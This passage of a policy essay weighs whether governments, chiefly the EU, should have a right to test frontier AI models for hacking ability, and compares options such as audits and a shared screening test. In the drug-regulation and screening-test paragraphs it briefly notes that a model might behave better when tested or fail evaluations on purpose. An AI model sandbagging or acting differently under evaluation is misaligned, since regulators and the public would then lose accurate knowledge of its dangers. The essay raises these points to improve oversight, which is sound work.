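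The threat is therefore credible, but those disputes were about personal data, competition and general uncertainty. No company appears to have publicly withheld a model from the EU just to avoid a government security test. A delay could still leave European defenders without a model that attackers elsewhere had found a way to use. Short deadlines and clear limits on what the regulator can demand would help more than giving up the right to test.

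Several governments might also demand the same tests. If six each wanted ten working days, one after another, testing would take twelve weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so the last government would still have been testing the old model when the new one came out. The governments could test at the same time, but the company would then have to support six teams at once and give all of them access with the safeguards off.

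### What companies and campaigners want

Anthropic has asked for American law to be stricter than the voluntary system it now works under. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June that every model above a computing threshold should have to undergo tests by a qualified third party for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of those areas, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei said Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because rules written before the risks were clear might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

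In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei added permanent evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development to his list of proposals. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he also warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One reason for caution is that a large company can afford compliance costs that might put a smaller rival out of business. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules, which is hard to explain as self-interest.

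OpenAI supports government testing in the United States, but it does not appear to have said whether the Commission should be able to demand a model.

The clearest evidence of the other companies' positions is their reactions to the Code of Practice in July 2025, though these don't show exactly what the companies think of compulsory hacking tests. Google signed the Code but warned that rules exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral signed, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders that month in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act.

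European industry groups have mostly had priorities other than testing. In October a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists put "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five demands, ahead of investment and talent, in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). After the June order, European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call — this is the reckoning* (2026) called for a summit on AI sovereignty and complained that Europe was not developing enough frontier models, something a right to inspect American models would do little to change.

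Some campaigners want much more than inspection. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) demands that companies prove their most powerful systems safe before building or releasing them. It also asks the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause in developing dangerous systems until independent evaluators are satisfied. Taken literally, the demand for proof could stop nearly every frontier model, because tests can find dangers in a model but can't prove it safe. The November letter is more practical, since it mainly asks the EU to use and strengthen powers it already has.

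Security researchers have often asked for protection for themselves as well as powers for regulators. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue or ban people who tested their products in good faith. Such protection would cost governments almost nothing and bring in many more testers, though only for models they could already use.

### Models that anyone can download

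Regulators hardly need a right to test an open-weight model once it has been released. UK AISI did not need a Chinese company's permission to test GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. A legal right could still help a regulator see the training records or the results of the developer's own tests.

If a test shows that an open-weight model is dangerous, the regulator can't undo its release. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the weights remained freely available, including on Hugging Face. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated the company. The AI Act applies to open models with systemic risk and requires foreign providers that sell in the EU to appoint a representative there, but CEPS says these rules do little to control copies of the weights.

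CEPS estimated in June that open models were about six months behind closed ones, citing a leaderboard on which the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3%. The leaderboard ranks answers to general questions, so it is weak evidence about hacking, but UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks is similar, at four to seven months. Tests of closed models give defenders a few months' warning, which is useful only if it reaches small organisations as well as the large companies that got early access to Mythos.

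CEPS proposes that the AI Office be able to test models' hacking ability itself instead of relying on developers' statements, and that platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, have legal duties. The first proposal makes sense particularly for open models, which the office can test without a dispute over access. The second would help keep dangerous models away from casual users and law-abiding businesses, but it would do much less against criminals, who need only one copy and can get it from a file-sharing network. CEPS itself notes that model files spread through mirrors and torrents, which weakens its claim that the platforms are a chokepoint.

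The best time to test an open-weight model is therefore before its release, when the company can still decide not to publish it. But the Commission's legal position is weakest then, because the Act may not cover unreleased models. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and the Commission can't easily reach a developer with no European business. But Virkkunen said in October that it had sent information requests to some Chinese companies, as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA.

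### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear sites

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator must certify before airlines can fly them. The comparison supports compulsory testing of products that can kill people who never agreed to the risk. It works less well for hacking, because aviation regulators mainly check whether an aircraft will fail by accident, not how much it would help a criminal. They also certify a fixed design, while AI companies keep changing their models.

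In aviation, the American regulator had the right to check more of the 737 MAX's design itself, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Drug regulation is closer to the AI Act in one respect, since the company runs the trials and the regulator checks the results and can inspect the sites. But by Amodei's estimate, a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, which is too long for an AI model that will be out of date within months. A model might also behave better because it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

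Nuclear safeguards are the closest European precedent for a right of access. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 gives the Commission's inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need in order to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The Commission is therefore used to inspecting dangerous technology on other people's premises. But its inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by weighing what is left, and no similar check would reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original intact. Most of the relevant data centres are also outside Europe, unlike the nuclear sites.

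### Options between voluntary testing and a full right

A government could require every frontier company to hire an approved independent auditor and send the full report to the regulator. This would spread the work and need fewer civil servants. To keep auditors from being lenient with their customers, the regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company. Amodei suggests a version in which the government authorises and inspects private testing organisations. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, companies hire their own auditors.

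Lawmakers could also reserve the strongest powers for models that reach a certain level of hacking ability. That would target the danger better than a computing threshold, but someone would first have to test a model to find out whether it had reached that level.

A cheap screening test would largely solve this. Every model above a computing threshold, and any smaller model the regulator had reason to worry about, would make ten attempts at a standard cyber range. A run on the range The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so at that rate the computing for ten attempts would cost $850. A model that succeeded even once would face a full test with its safeguards off. The regulator would have to replace the range regularly, and failing all ten attempts should not rule out a later test, since a model might fail on purpose.

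Governments could also accept one another's results. European and American aviation regulators do this for much of their work, but after the 737 MAX crashes the European regulator carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft about ten weeks after the American regulator did. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for international collaboration on testing frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The November letter calls for the EU to back a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

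Governments could recognize each other's results most easily for the screening test, because each could run the same tasks and compare scores. Results from a full test would be harder to recognize, because their value depends on details that the testers may have promised to keep secret. A government may also want to test a model against its own power grid or hospital software, and foreign results cannot replace that test.

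The most promising combination is probably compulsory audits for all leading companies, a shared screening test, and a full right to test the models that score highly on it. This would spare companies most of the duplicate work and limit the number of testers who get access to models with their safeguards off. Each government would still need its own legal right to test, because there may be no foreign test result for it to accept.
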